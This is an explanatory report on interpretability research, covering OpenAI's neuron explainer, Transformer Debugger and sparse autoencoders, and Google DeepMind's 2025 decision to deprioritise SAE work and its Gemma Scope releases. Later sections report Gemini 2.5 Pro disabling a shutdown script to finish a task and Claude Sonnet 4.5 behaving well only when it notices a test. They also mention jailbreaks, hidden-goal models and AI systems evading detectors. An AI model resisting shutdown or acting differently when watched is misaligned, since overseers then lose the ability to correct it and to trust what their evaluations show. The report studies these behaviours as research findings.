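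An OpenAI email, which a customer quoted in a forum post titled *Old models are already gone*, set 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for text-davinci-003 and other older text-completion models. Any script that named one of them had to change. OpenAI also plans to shut down the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. Changing a model's name in the code is quick, but scores from different simulators aren't directly comparable, so a researcher can't simply extend the 2023 dataset with a new model.

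### The explainer's files and repository

The storage has lasted better than the API. OpenAI put the explanations and activations on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and some early users had trouble accessing them. One complained that the demonstration notebooks did not work at all. Lee's group changed the loading code in their copy so that it worked without an Azure account. The paper, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), has the same title as the announcement and is in the same storage area as the data. OpenAI was still serving the paper in June 2026, so the storage account was still open, though this doesn't prove that every data file was still there.

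The recorded activations also differ slightly from those of the original GPT-2 because of a bug in GELU, the function that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its activation. SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, mentions the repository's notice about the bug. The differences hardly matter to someone reading descriptions, but they could confuse someone trying to reproduce an exact value.

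Outsiders did much of the recorded work on the repository. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai / automated-interpretability issue stats* counted 18 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), of which OpenAI had merged 10. Seven of the 18 came from Johnny Lin, who runs Neuronpedia. At the time of the count, in 2025, nobody had opened an issue or a pull request for a year.

Lin also maintained a separate copy, which Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* describes as modified for new models and longer passages. Neuronpedia used it with GPT-4o and other models that came out after the original release to explain latents of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma models. PyPI's *automated-interpretability* packages the code "with some updates" and states that it has no official affiliation with OpenAI. The method kept working with newer models largely because Lin, an outsider, needed it for his own website.

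### What Transformer Debugger did

OpenAI released Transformer Debugger in March 2024 to help users work out what a neuron contributes to a model's answer, which a description of when the neuron is active doesn't explain. The tool combined the automatic descriptions with SAEs and let users investigate a small model without writing code.

OpenAI's demonstration videos use a well-known example from research on GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A user could enter the prompt and ask why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John". The debugger then listed the neurons, SAE latents and attention heads (which move information between tokens) that contributed to that prediction. The user could open any of these components to see an automatically generated description and the passages on which it was most active.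 For this prompt, some of the important components are "name mover" heads, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the place where the model makes its prediction.

The user could then test the explanation by switching off a head and running the model again. If the preference for "Mary" shrank, the head had contributed to it. The user could also trace connections back to earlier components and assemble a circuit, a group of parts that together perform the task. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool* quotes Jan Leike, who then co-led the team responsible for the tool, calling it "a quick and easy way to discover circuits manually".

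Each user ran a private copy of the debugger instead of visiting a public website. According to the setup instructions reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, users had to install Python and Node.js and run two programs, a server that ran GPT-2 and fetched data from OpenAI's Azure storage, and a web application that displayed the results. This arrangement spared OpenAI the cost of hosting a viewer for everyone, but users had to keep two sets of software libraries working and still relied on OpenAI for the files.

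### Whether anyone maintained the debugger

Problems with the files appeared almost at once. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai/transformer-debugger issues and pull requests* lists a change from around the launch by Henk Tillman, one of the tool's developers, to make the Azure paths work without credentials. Soon afterwards a user reported that they could not download the model files from Azure. That report was still open in about November 2024, as were others about a browser page that displayed incorrectly, a web application that could not connect to its server, and an error when the server looked up an attention head.

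An outside contributor proposed updating the model that writes and scores descriptions, first to GPT-4 Turbo and then to GPT-4o. The list shows both proposals as closed, which may mean that OpenAI accepted them or that somebody dismissed them.

The last code push recorded by Ecosyste.ms was on 4 June 2024, less than three months after the release. Its spring 2025 entry lists 4,075 stars and nine open issues; there were also nine the previous autumn. OpenAI had not archived the repository, the step that had made Lucid read-only, so people could still report problems there. By early 2026 the repository had 4,110 stars, according to SourcePulse's *transformer-debugger*, which rated the project's responsiveness as "inactive". No one had opened an issue or pull request in the previous 30 days, and the latest commit was more than a year old.

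As with Lucid, popularity did not ensure maintenance. The same SourcePulse page lists TransformerLens, which has fewer stars (about 3,000), as updated the day before.

"Unmaintained" describes the debugger better than "broken". The open reports show that it failed for some people, but a user's own setup can also cause connection and display errors. The MIT licence allows anyone to repair it, but there is less reason to do so than in 2024, because it was built for GPT-2 and other software now does similar work on newer models.

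### The 2024 sparse autoencoders

In June 2024 OpenAI published a paper on training SAEs at large scale, together with code, SAEs for GPT-2 small and a viewer. These SAEs use a rule called TopK instead of the thresholds described earlier. For each token, TopK keeps the k highest-scoring latents and sets the rest to zero. Developers can therefore choose the maximum number of active latents directly, such as 32, rather than adjusting λ to reach it.

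The largest SAE in the paper had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations. OpenAI did not release its weights, and outsiders could not have used them properly because GPT-4's activations are not public. They could only browse some of the latents in the viewer. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the time that the viewer covered 65,536 of them, about 0.4%, and showed their activations on public text. If that site closes, outsiders will lose their only view of the GPT-4 results and will be unable to recreate it.

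The GPT-2 part is much more robust. In the example code in OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders*, a user loads GPT-2 through TransformerLens and reads an SAE file from OpenAI's cloud storage. At least some of the SAE weights are also stored outside OpenAI. Neuronpedia's page *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI*, still online in 2026, lists a source for one set under the account name jbloom. An SAE in that set has 131,072 latents and about 201 million weights in its two main matrices, more than the 124 million parameters in GPT-2 small.

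Researchers who want a small, familiar model for teaching or quick experiments can still use GPT-2 and the SAEs, despite the model's age.

OpenAI's repository for the SAEs has had little recent activity as well. In spring 2026, SourcePulse's *sparse_autoencoder* listed 582 stars, a last commit from about a year earlier and one pull request in the previous 30 days.

### The end of the Superalignment team

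OpenAI's Superalignment team built both the debugger and the 2024 SAEs. The company had formed the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Leike, left OpenAI. The company then dissolved the team and moved its remaining work into other groups.

The debugger's last recorded push came less than three weeks later. The record doesn't establish whether the dissolution caused development to stop, despite the close timing. OpenAI still released the SAEs after the team had ended. One of the debugger's last proposed changes, by a contributor called TomDLT (apparently Tom Dupré la Tour, one of its developers), added the TopK rule that those SAEs use. The developers may have been finishing planned work, or they may have intended to do more and been reassigned.

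Several people who knew the code had left OpenAI. By January 2025, Jeff Wu was at Anthropic and William Saunders was at METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, according to Sharkey and colleagues. The two had led the neuron explainer project and helped build the debugger. Cammarata, who had the original idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, has left too. Leo Gao and Dan Mossing, who worked on the explainer and the debugger, stayed and continued to publish interpretability research at OpenAI, so Atkinson and Feucht were exaggerating when they called its interpretability team "departed but not forgotten" in December 2024.

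### Cheaper explanations from outside OpenAI

Researchers kept using automatic explanation after OpenAI's code fell out of use. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Anthropic used a similar method to describe SAE latents in its Claude models. The paper is from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that wrote its own open-source library for the task.

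Cost was one reason EleutherAI started again. It estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 to explain 1.5 million SAE latents for GPT-2, while its own version would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama's explanations were somewhat worse than Claude's but still reasonably good.

Most of the saving came from replacing simulation with simpler tests. In one, a model reads a description of a latent and several passages, then picks the passages on which the latent should be active. In another, the model judges whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. Both tests require only short answers, so they work even if a company doesn't reveal token probabilities.

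EleutherAI also criticised simulation for favouring recall. Simulation rewards a description for covering everything a latent responds to, but doesn't penalise it enough for covering other things. For example, the description "words about sport" might score well for a latent that responds only to tennis. This criticism is consistent with the OpenAI team's earlier observation that GPT-4's explanations were too broad.

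Researchers who use open models also don't depend on a company's schedule for retiring models. A laboratory that keeps a copy of the Llama weights can run the same explainer and the same test years later. The library still needs maintenance, and it was getting some in February 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EleutherAI/delphi issues and pull requests* lists five pull requests closed within about a week that month, under the library's newer name, Delphi.

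### OpenAI's sparse networks

In November 2025 OpenAI published research that tried to avoid the need for explainers and SAEs by training a language model to be easier to understand from the start. Gao and Mossing were among the researchers. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. The method forces most of the weights to zero during training, so each neuron keeps only a few connections.

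The researchers gave the models small tasks in Python code, then removed every part of the model that a task didn't need. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit they found, an early layer detects the quotation mark and whether it is single or double. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching one. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar language-modelling performance.

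OpenAI released trained sparse models along with code for running them and viewing their circuits. It is unclear whether the company still maintains the code. The models were made for research and were never versions of ChatGPT, so a new ChatGPT model does not make the release obsolete. Their circuits also don't explain how ChatGPT works. Sparse training takes far more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same ability, which makes it impractical for the largest models. The researchers have experimented with "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one. Like an SAE, a bridge fits one model and would need retraining for another.

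## Google DeepMind's 2025 decision to deprioritise sparse autoencoder research

In March 2025, eight months after releasing hundreds of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it was cutting back its research on them. OpenAI, by contrast, never announced that it had stopped work on its language-model tools.

### What Gemma Scope contained and cost

The team released Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. Until then, most work with SAEs had covered either small models or a single layer of a larger one, and companies had trained some of the best-known SAEs on models that outsiders could not run. Gemma Scope covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 9B (42 layers). Each layer had SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. The release also included SAEs for a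 few layers of Gemma 2 27B and of the chat version of the 9B model, and one set of transcoders for the 2B model.

Lieberum and colleagues counted more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. They had trained several versions of each SAE with different numbers of active latents, so the full download contained more than 2,000 SAEs.

Training the autoencoders took over 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. In their announcement, Lieberum and colleagues compared it instead with Gemma 2 9B, putting it at about 15% of that model's training compute. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, in July 2025, described the training as taking "GPT-3-level compute", which is about five times too high. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, roughly the size of a million copies of English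 Wikipedia. It calculated that regenerating the activations even once would typically have cost at least ten times as much as storing them for 10 to 100 days.

The main reason for the release was that few outsiders could afford this expense. The team particularly wanted people to trace computations through many layers, which is impossible with SAEs for only one layer.

The paper called SAEs an immature technique and said that researchers had not agreed on a reliable way to measure their quality. The team mainly measured how much worse Gemma predicted text when an SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation, and compared SAEs with similar numbers of active latents.

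### Why the team chose a practical test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the March 2025 findings as an informal post. Seven of its eight authors had also worked on the Gemma Scope paper, so most of the people assessing SAEs had put a great deal of work into them.

They had no list of a model's true concepts to check latents against. The latents clearly had more structure than chance would produce, but anyone who typed an ordinary sentence into Neuronpedia would find that many active latents didn't match their descriptions well. Some latents also showed "absorption". In Wiblin's example, a latent activates on words that start with E, except "elephant", which activates a different latent instead.

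The team therefore looked for a downstream task that people could describe and score without mentioning interpretability. The researchers reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with something as hard as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make something possible that was difficult without them.

They chose to detect harmful requests in situations that differed from the training examples. A classifier can do well in training by learning a spurious correlation, a pattern that happens to separate the examples but doesn't hold elsewhere. If every harmful example ended in a bracket, for instance, a classifier could score perfectly by looking for brackets. An ordinary linear probe, which the team called a dense probe, has a weight for every number in the activation. With thousands of weights, it has plenty of room to pick up accidental patterns. A sparse probe uses only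 a few SAE latents:

v₁f₁(x) + v₂f₂(x) + … + v_k f_k(x) + c

If those latents represented concepts such as violence or danger, the brackets should not affect the sparse probe, and it should work better on new data. The researchers expected the dense probe to perform better on familiar prompts, and thought the sparse probe might perform better on unfamiliar ones.

### The harmful-intent experiment

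Each prompt's label depended on what the user wanted, whether or not the model complied. A request for help with cybercrime counted as harmful even if a jailbreak had got the model to answer it.

The training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts, including role-play scenarios and a string of text designed to defeat safety training. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 of the same kind for validation.

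The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, including a dataset of innocent requests that models often refuse by mistake. It used two jailbreaks that were absent from the probes' training data. It also used new misleading harmless prompts, some of which asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters, while others asked for synonyms of the key words in such a request. Where the team had jailbreaks of varying strength, it trained the probes on the weaker ones to make the test harder.

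All the probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Taking the highest value over the whole prompt generally worked best, although using only the activations at the marker that closes the user's turn did about as well.

| Probe | Prompts like those in training | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe on the activation | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit the training data | Much worse than the dense probe |
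| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 below the dense probe | 0.048 below the dense probe |

An AUC of 0.999 means that the dense probe misranked about one in a thousand pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The same kind of probe on the SAE's reconstruction misranked about one pair in twenty.

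That comparison is especially useful because it doesn't depend on choosing the right latents. The dense probe's weighted sum splits into two parts:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂)

A probe given only the reconstruction x̂ loses the information in the SAE's error. This loss hardly mattered on familiar prompts but did matter on new ones, so the SAE had discarded information that helped the probe generalise.

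Sparse probes with twenty latents could learn the training data, but the dense probe handled new jailbreaks better, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The size of the gap is less clear. The sparse probes are "distinctly worse" in the post's summary, but in the detailed results, using five or more latents largely closed the gap, though a small one generally remained.

The researchers also worried that the training data put their SAEs at an unfair disadvantage. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on web-style text formatted as user messages, with no replies from the model. Training new SAEs from scratch on real chats and training the existing ones further on chats helped by about the same amount. The further training closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, although the best single latent came close to the probe in some cases. Resetting some latents before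 the further training, or adding the harmful prompts to the training text, made no clear difference.

The dense probe's success was a surprise. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda explained that jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing but not from recognising that a request was harmful. He also warned that people would probably be too impressed by the 99.9% figure. Users had designed these jailbreaks to get past the model's refusals, and few had yet had a chance to attack a probe.

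### Where the SAEs helped

SAEs helped the team find a problem in its data before it trained the final probes. The researchers looked for the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, and one of the strongest seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only Alpaca, the harmless set, contained questions, because every harmful example was an instruction. They also found other formatting differences and removed them.

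The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs because the dense probe was trained on data that SAEs had helped to clean. Without that cleaning, it would presumably have picked up some of the same accidental patterns. But a parallel study led by Kantamneni found such problems more simply, by reading the passages that a linear probe scored highest. Smith and colleagues thought this would have worked for them too, although they weren't sure they would have thought to look without the SAE.

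This use of SAEs depends less than others on having the latest model. An old SAE can't explain what happens inside a new model, but the researchers were studying the text. They could use Gemma 2 and its SAEs to look for flaws in a dataset, such as all the questions being in one half, before training something on a different, larger model.

### What the team decided

The team announced in the post that it was deprioritising fundamental SAE research (work on understanding and improving SAEs) "for the moment". It planned instead to study subjects such as what changes inside a model during further training, what happens inside models deliberately trained to deceive, and how reasoning models think. SAEs would remain one of its tools, particularly for exploring puzzling behaviour.

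The researchers also thought the field as a whole had invested too much in SAEs, though they called this speculation. They did not expect SAEs, transcoders or related methods to transform interpretability soon, if ever. But they said that SAEs were not useless and that not everyone should stop working on them. They would consider returning to SAE research if they found an especially important and tractable direction, or if somebody made significant progress on the core problems. One encouraging sign was the Matryoshka SAE, which seemed to reduce absorption with a fairly small change to the training formula.

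After the decision, the team did not withdraw the published Gemma Scope weights or tell people to stop using them, and nine months later it released a larger set, Gemma Scope 2.

The decision did affect work that was still under way. The post included a new way of training SAEs to avoid latents that are active on a large share of tokens, which are often hard to interpret. The usual penalty on active latents depends only on the total of their frequencies. If pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, the average penalty is λ(p₁ + p₂ + …). Two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens cost the same as one at 1% and another at 19%. The team added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, so each latent costs

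λ pᵢ (1 + pᵢ/ω)

where ω sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With ω at 0.1, the even pair costs 0.40λ and the uneven pair about 0.56λ. This largely eliminated the very frequent latents, and the SAEs reconstructed activations only slightly less well.

Smith and colleagues had not tested the new SAEs on probing or other downstream tasks, and they suspected that training might have split each frequent latent into several rarer ones that were just as hard to interpret. When a commenter asked whether some frequent latents might represent something real, one of the researchers agreed that this was plausible and said the team would probably have checked further if it had been continuing with SAEs. Instead, the team published the idea for others to test, in a write-up that still contained reminders to add missing links.

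### The other evidence behind the decision

The team acknowledged that a single experiment on one model and one concept could not have justified the change on its own. The SAE might have done badly because it learned the relevant concepts poorly or missed some of them. It might also have learned the spurious patterns as well as the real ones, so that a sparse probe would not favour the real ones. Or "harmful intent", as the datasets' creators defined it, might not be a simple combination of concepts that Gemma uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would have done badly. The researchers guessed that several of these explanations were true.

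The DeepMind researchers gave more weight to the pattern across studies. Kantamneni's group had compared probes on a wide range of datasets and found that SAE probes performed best only rarely, mostly when many labels were wrong and perhaps when there were few examples. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Other groups had reported poor results from using SAEs to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. A reply listed on *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford web page, has since disputed the steering result. Its title states that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

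Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. They took each latent's highest value over the whole prompt, which helped when the evidence was spread across many tokens. Kantamneni's group found that this method could beat a probe on a single token but did not consistently beat probes that also used the whole prompt. The remaining SAE successes were mostly on narrow tasks, such as controlling whether a model writes regular expressions, a notation for searching text.

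Nanda later stressed that the probing experiment was only one factor in his change of mind. In an exchange on X, which the Anthropic researcher Marks copied into the comments, Nanda gave three reasons that he had weighed together: several practical tests had failed, SAEs had turned out to have many technical faults, and their few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovering unexpected things. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, good uses for them should not have been so hard to find. He added that his team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved.

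### Was it a fair test of SAEs?

Marks thought the experiment tested the wrong claim. Even if an SAE divided Gemma's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few of those concepts might generalise no better than a dense one. The experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a small number of sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find them. Marks considered the result valuable but saw it as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general. He argued that nobody is interpreting anything when a dense probe is used purely as a classifier, so its better performance suggests that the task did not need interpretability.

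Another commenter similarly argued that the model might have no concept of "harmful intent", only a slightly different one, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent", that nearly always agrees with it. A good SAE should find the model's concept, and would then perform worse than a probe trained on the human concept. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it was about to refuse.

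These objections are strong if the question is whether SAEs reveal how a model represents things, but weaker if it is whether a company should use SAEs to catch harmful requests, since the company cares about the human definition of harm. Nanda answered Marks along these lines, saying that if the case for SAEs was practical, they had to work on tasks people cared about. He would have accepted a slightly worse result than the dense probe's, but he thought such a clear gap meant that the SAE had not found the right concepts, whatever the reason.

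The researcher Tom McGrath raised a different objection. He was puzzled by the focus on one method, and said that only learning without labels could find something new in a model, which a probe for a known concept can't do. Nanda agreed that finding "unknown unknowns" remained promising. But he said that SAEs were originally also supposed to represent concepts crisply and break down activations completely, and that those were the claims his team had tested.

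The two sides agreed on more by the end of the exchange than at the start. A reply from the DeepMind side compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which group data without labelled examples. Such algorithms can generate ideas quickly, but they often draw boundaries between groups in odd places, and a method trained on labels usually does better once somebody knows what to look for. Marks agreed and said he had always treated SAEs this way. He accepted that people who had expected a complete inventory of a model's concepts had more reason to change their minds.

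They still disagreed about why interpretability was worth doing. Marks estimated that only about 35% of its expected value lay in discovering unexpected problems. He saw more value in controlling which cues a model relies on when no suitable data exists to separate good cues from bad ones. In his example, a classifier guesses people's professions from short biographies and uses gender as a cue. His group had removed the gender-related latents without needing any examples labelled by gender. However, deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than it had looked. A commenter also doubted that suitable data would often be missing in practice, given how much effort interpretability itself takes.

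Nanda regarded one of Marks's experiments as a success for SAEs. Marks's group had trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged several teams to find it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a team with an SAE won so quickly that its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Marks had been more cautious in the exchange on X. He pointed out that searching the training data by meaning, without looking inside the model, had also worked well, and he took this as a sign that fewer tasks need interpretability than he had thought.

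### The December 2025 retrospective

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended the team's argument from SAEs to the whole field. The team had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would now choose problems that mattered for the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) and try the simplest methods first.

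Google DeepMind described its 2024 SAE research as a case of "significant tactical errors". For months, the researchers had tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. They succeeded, but nobody could say how a partial reduction in error helped users. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great result, but it was unrealistic. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the same week, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, the months before Gemma Scope was released. The Gemma Scope paper had relied mainly on measurements of reconstruction accuracy for a given number of active latents.

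The team's remedy was the proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for a goal researchers can't yet test directly. For example, a researcher who wants to uncover hidden goals in future AI systems could train a current model to have a hidden goal, then see whether colleagues can find it. The task has to resemble the real problem closely enough for success to be informative. The team warned that researchers can also exploit a proxy task. A lie detector that only detects a model writing "I should lie now" might pass a test but miss real deception.

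Proxy tasks had shown the team more clearly where SAEs were useful. SAEs were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as latents that are active when a prompt names a person or place the model has learned facts about. Strengthening or weakening these latents could make the model produce a made-up answer or respond that it did not know. Researchers who already knew what they were looking for did better by collecting examples of it and using a simpler method. The team mentioned one partial exception, a study in which SAEs made better detectors of personal information, though not when the data was only in English.

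### A simple vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the December post's main example, the rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's usual alignment tests fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at noticing tests and behaved well when it noticed one, so the tests could no longer show how it might behave with real users.

Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They took one prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real conversation, and subtracted the activations for the second from those for the first:

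v = a(test) − a(real)

The result, v, is a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". While Sonnet worked through the evaluation, they subtracted a multiple of v from its activations:

x_new = x − c v

Sonnet then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Google DeepMind's team was struck that a vector from a single pair of prompts had this effect, and that SAEs did no better. In 2024 the team would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from such an abstract idea.

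Another possible explanation for the 8% is that the vector also contained something related to bad behaviour, so that subtracting it caused some of the misconduct it appeared to reveal. The team thought this unlikely, and said that its new approach rested on lessons from many projects and did not depend on this example. In this case, as in others, a simple method did at least as well as SAEs when researchers already knew what concept they wanted.

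The team drew a similar lesson from its own work on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown did, it always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

In the December post, the team said it no longer considered very small models such as GPT-2 small a good place for open-ended exploration, because researchers might discover quirks that tell them little about modern systems. That counts against releases like OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, even when the files work perfectly. But the team also said that what counts as a simple method depends on what a researcher already has, so someone with access to trained transcoders and an easy way to draw attribution graphs should treat them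 as standard tools. Much of the case against SAEs is that training them takes a lot of resources, and people who download a finished set don't have to train them.

### The argument over pragmatism

Most critics of the December post accepted the team's account of SAEs but objected to its general conclusion. In the comments, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful. He said Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only work likely to be useful within ten years. He thought much of AI safety research seemed to have given up on understanding intelligence.

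Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the March post, replied that most progress comes from incremental work, and that many people sincerely believe such work can reduce the risk from AI. Ngo then narrowed the complaint. He considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than much of the field, but wanted more research that might reveal something fundamental and fewer projects that mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians.

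Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, argued for open-ended science with a story about Galileo. Venetian glassmakers had perfected lenses for spectacles, and the city's senators wanted telescopes for spotting ships. Galileo pointed his at the sky for no practical reason and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been trying to settle a major scientific dispute, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story is closer to Google DeepMind's position, since the team also recommended curiosity motivated by a serious question. It suggested exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for an objective test of any findings.

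Even that may be too strict for some groups. Jack Lindsey, who led the Sonnet 4.5 work at Anthropic, told Google DeepMind's team that he found objective tests useful at the end of a project but not much help during it. The steering work had begun when his group wondered what would happen if Sonnet believed it was talking to real users. The team replied that Lindsey's group was likely to find something interesting wherever it looked, because it had unusually good judgement and early access to new models, two advantages that most researchers lack.

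The team acknowledged that it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering "in a strictly technical sense", but not on making AI safe. It denied trying to prove its usefulness to Google, and said it had considerable freedom to choose its own work. Its members disagreed about how much basic research the field needed. A commenter whose 2021 list of AI safety problems had left out interpretability thanked Nanda for changing course publicly, but said the disappointing results had been foreseeable for years.

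The fullest defence of the older ambition, a full account of the network, came from OpenAI's Leo Gao, who had worked on its SAEs and sparse networks. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compared partial methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, and a full account to using a proper debugger, which can expose wrong assumptions that the programmer didn't know they had made. Gao also thought methods would be more likely to keep working on future models if people understood why they worked on current ones.

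Gao disagreed that ambitious research lacks good feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with predictions based on their explanations and see whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so the field has to use weaker tests and tighten them gradually. Gao thought this left plenty of room to measure progress. Google DeepMind's team would want evidence that a better score also helps with some task outside interpretability. It had lacked such evidence for SAEs in 2024.

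A commenter questioned whether Gao's goal was possible, since a model contains far more detail than one person can hold in mind, and any claim about one part could be wrong because of something hidden in another. If "full understanding" only meant explanations that were more reliable than today's, the commenter saw little difference from the pragmatic approach. Another reader disagreed, arguing that an AI system under pressure from simple detectors might learn to disguise the signals they rely on, and that a deeper account of its workings might be harder to fool. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published later that month, agreed with the pragmatists that research should be tied to real behaviour and data, but argued that both camps were missing something.

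## Gemma Scope after the decision: outside use and a second release

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, the same month its interpretability team called its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a tactical mistake. It covers Gemma 3, the open model family that followed Gemma 2. In the company's blog post, McDougall and colleagues wrote that the suite was, to their knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. To make it, they stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion parameters.

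### What the suite contains

Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base version and a chat version. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the new suite has SAEs for three places in every layer of all ten models, as well as transcoders for every layer. The original suite covered every layer of only two models, plus a few layers of Gemma 2 27B and of one chat model.

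At each place, users can choose an SAE with about 16,000 or 262,000 latents, and with few or many of them active per token. The chat version of Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, with three places per layer and four SAEs at each place, so its basic set contains 408 SAEs. The team also trained a wider range of sizes at four layers of each model, up to about a million latents. For Gemma 3 4B, an SAE of that size has about 5.4 billion parameters, more than the model itself.

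The suite also has tools that span several layers. A crosscoder uses one set of latents for the activations of four layers, so a concept that persists through the model doesn't need a separate latent in each. A cross-layer transcoder has latents that read the input of one layer's MLP and contribute to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Every such pair of layers needs its own table of weights, so a model with 20 layers needs 20 × 21 / 2 = 210 tables, and one with 40 layers needs 820. The computation required is probably why McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest model sizes. To save time, they started each multi-layer tool from trained single-layer SAEs, leaving out latents that closely resembled one they had already picked from an earlier layer.

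The team recommends SAEs with 30–60 active latents per token for most purposes. Those exist only at the four selected layers, so anyone who wants to follow a concept through every layer has to use a sparser or denser set.

### Repairs to the original design

Gemma Scope 2 uses a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption, in which an "elephant" latent takes over from the latent for words starting with E. In its usual form, the loss takes the latents in a fixed order and asks the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and finally the whole set:

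L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. Suppose "starts with E" and "elephant" correspond to perpendicular unit vectors e and p, and the model's activation on "elephant" is e + p. An SAE could represent this with two active latents, one for e and one for p, for a penalty of 2λ. It could also give the "elephant" latent the combined direction e + p and leave the "starts with E" latent off, which reduces the penalty to λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so ordinary training favors the second option, which is absorption.

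The loss can also include a term for the squared error of the reconstruction from the E latent alone. This error is ‖e + p‖² = 2 when the latent is off, because the reconstruction is zero, and 1 when it is on, because only p is missing. The total loss is 2 + λ with absorption and 1 + 2λ without it, so training keeps the E latent active whenever λ is below 1.

There was already some evidence that Matryoshka training works on real models. In Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAE designs, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures, including absorption. McDougall and colleagues did not report an absorption score for Gemma Scope 2. They also left open whether Matryoshka training fixes a related problem, in which a broad latent in a small SAE splits into several narrow ones in a larger SAE.

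The second repair targeted very frequent latents. The team added a modified form of the penalty it had published in March 2025, and no latent in the SAEs it checked was active on more than 10% of tokens. If Gemma 3 uses some concept that often, the SAE now has to split it among several latents or leave it out. This leaves open whether some frequent latents represent something real, a question a commenter had raised in March.

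The main penalty on active latents changed too. In the original suite, developers chose λ and then found out how many latents were active. The new penalty takes a target number, L*, and grows with the squared distance from it:

λ (2/L*) (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

With a target of 50 active latents, an SAE with either 40 or 60 receives a penalty of 4λ. This made it easier to train SAEs with similar sparsity for ten different models.

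The chat SAEs were a particular weakness in the March 2025 probing experiment, where further training on real chats closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. For Gemma Scope 2, the team took user prompts from two public collections, had the Gemma 3 chat models answer them, and fine-tuned a copy of every base-model SAE on these conversations. The team didn't say whether this closed the gap on Gemma 3.

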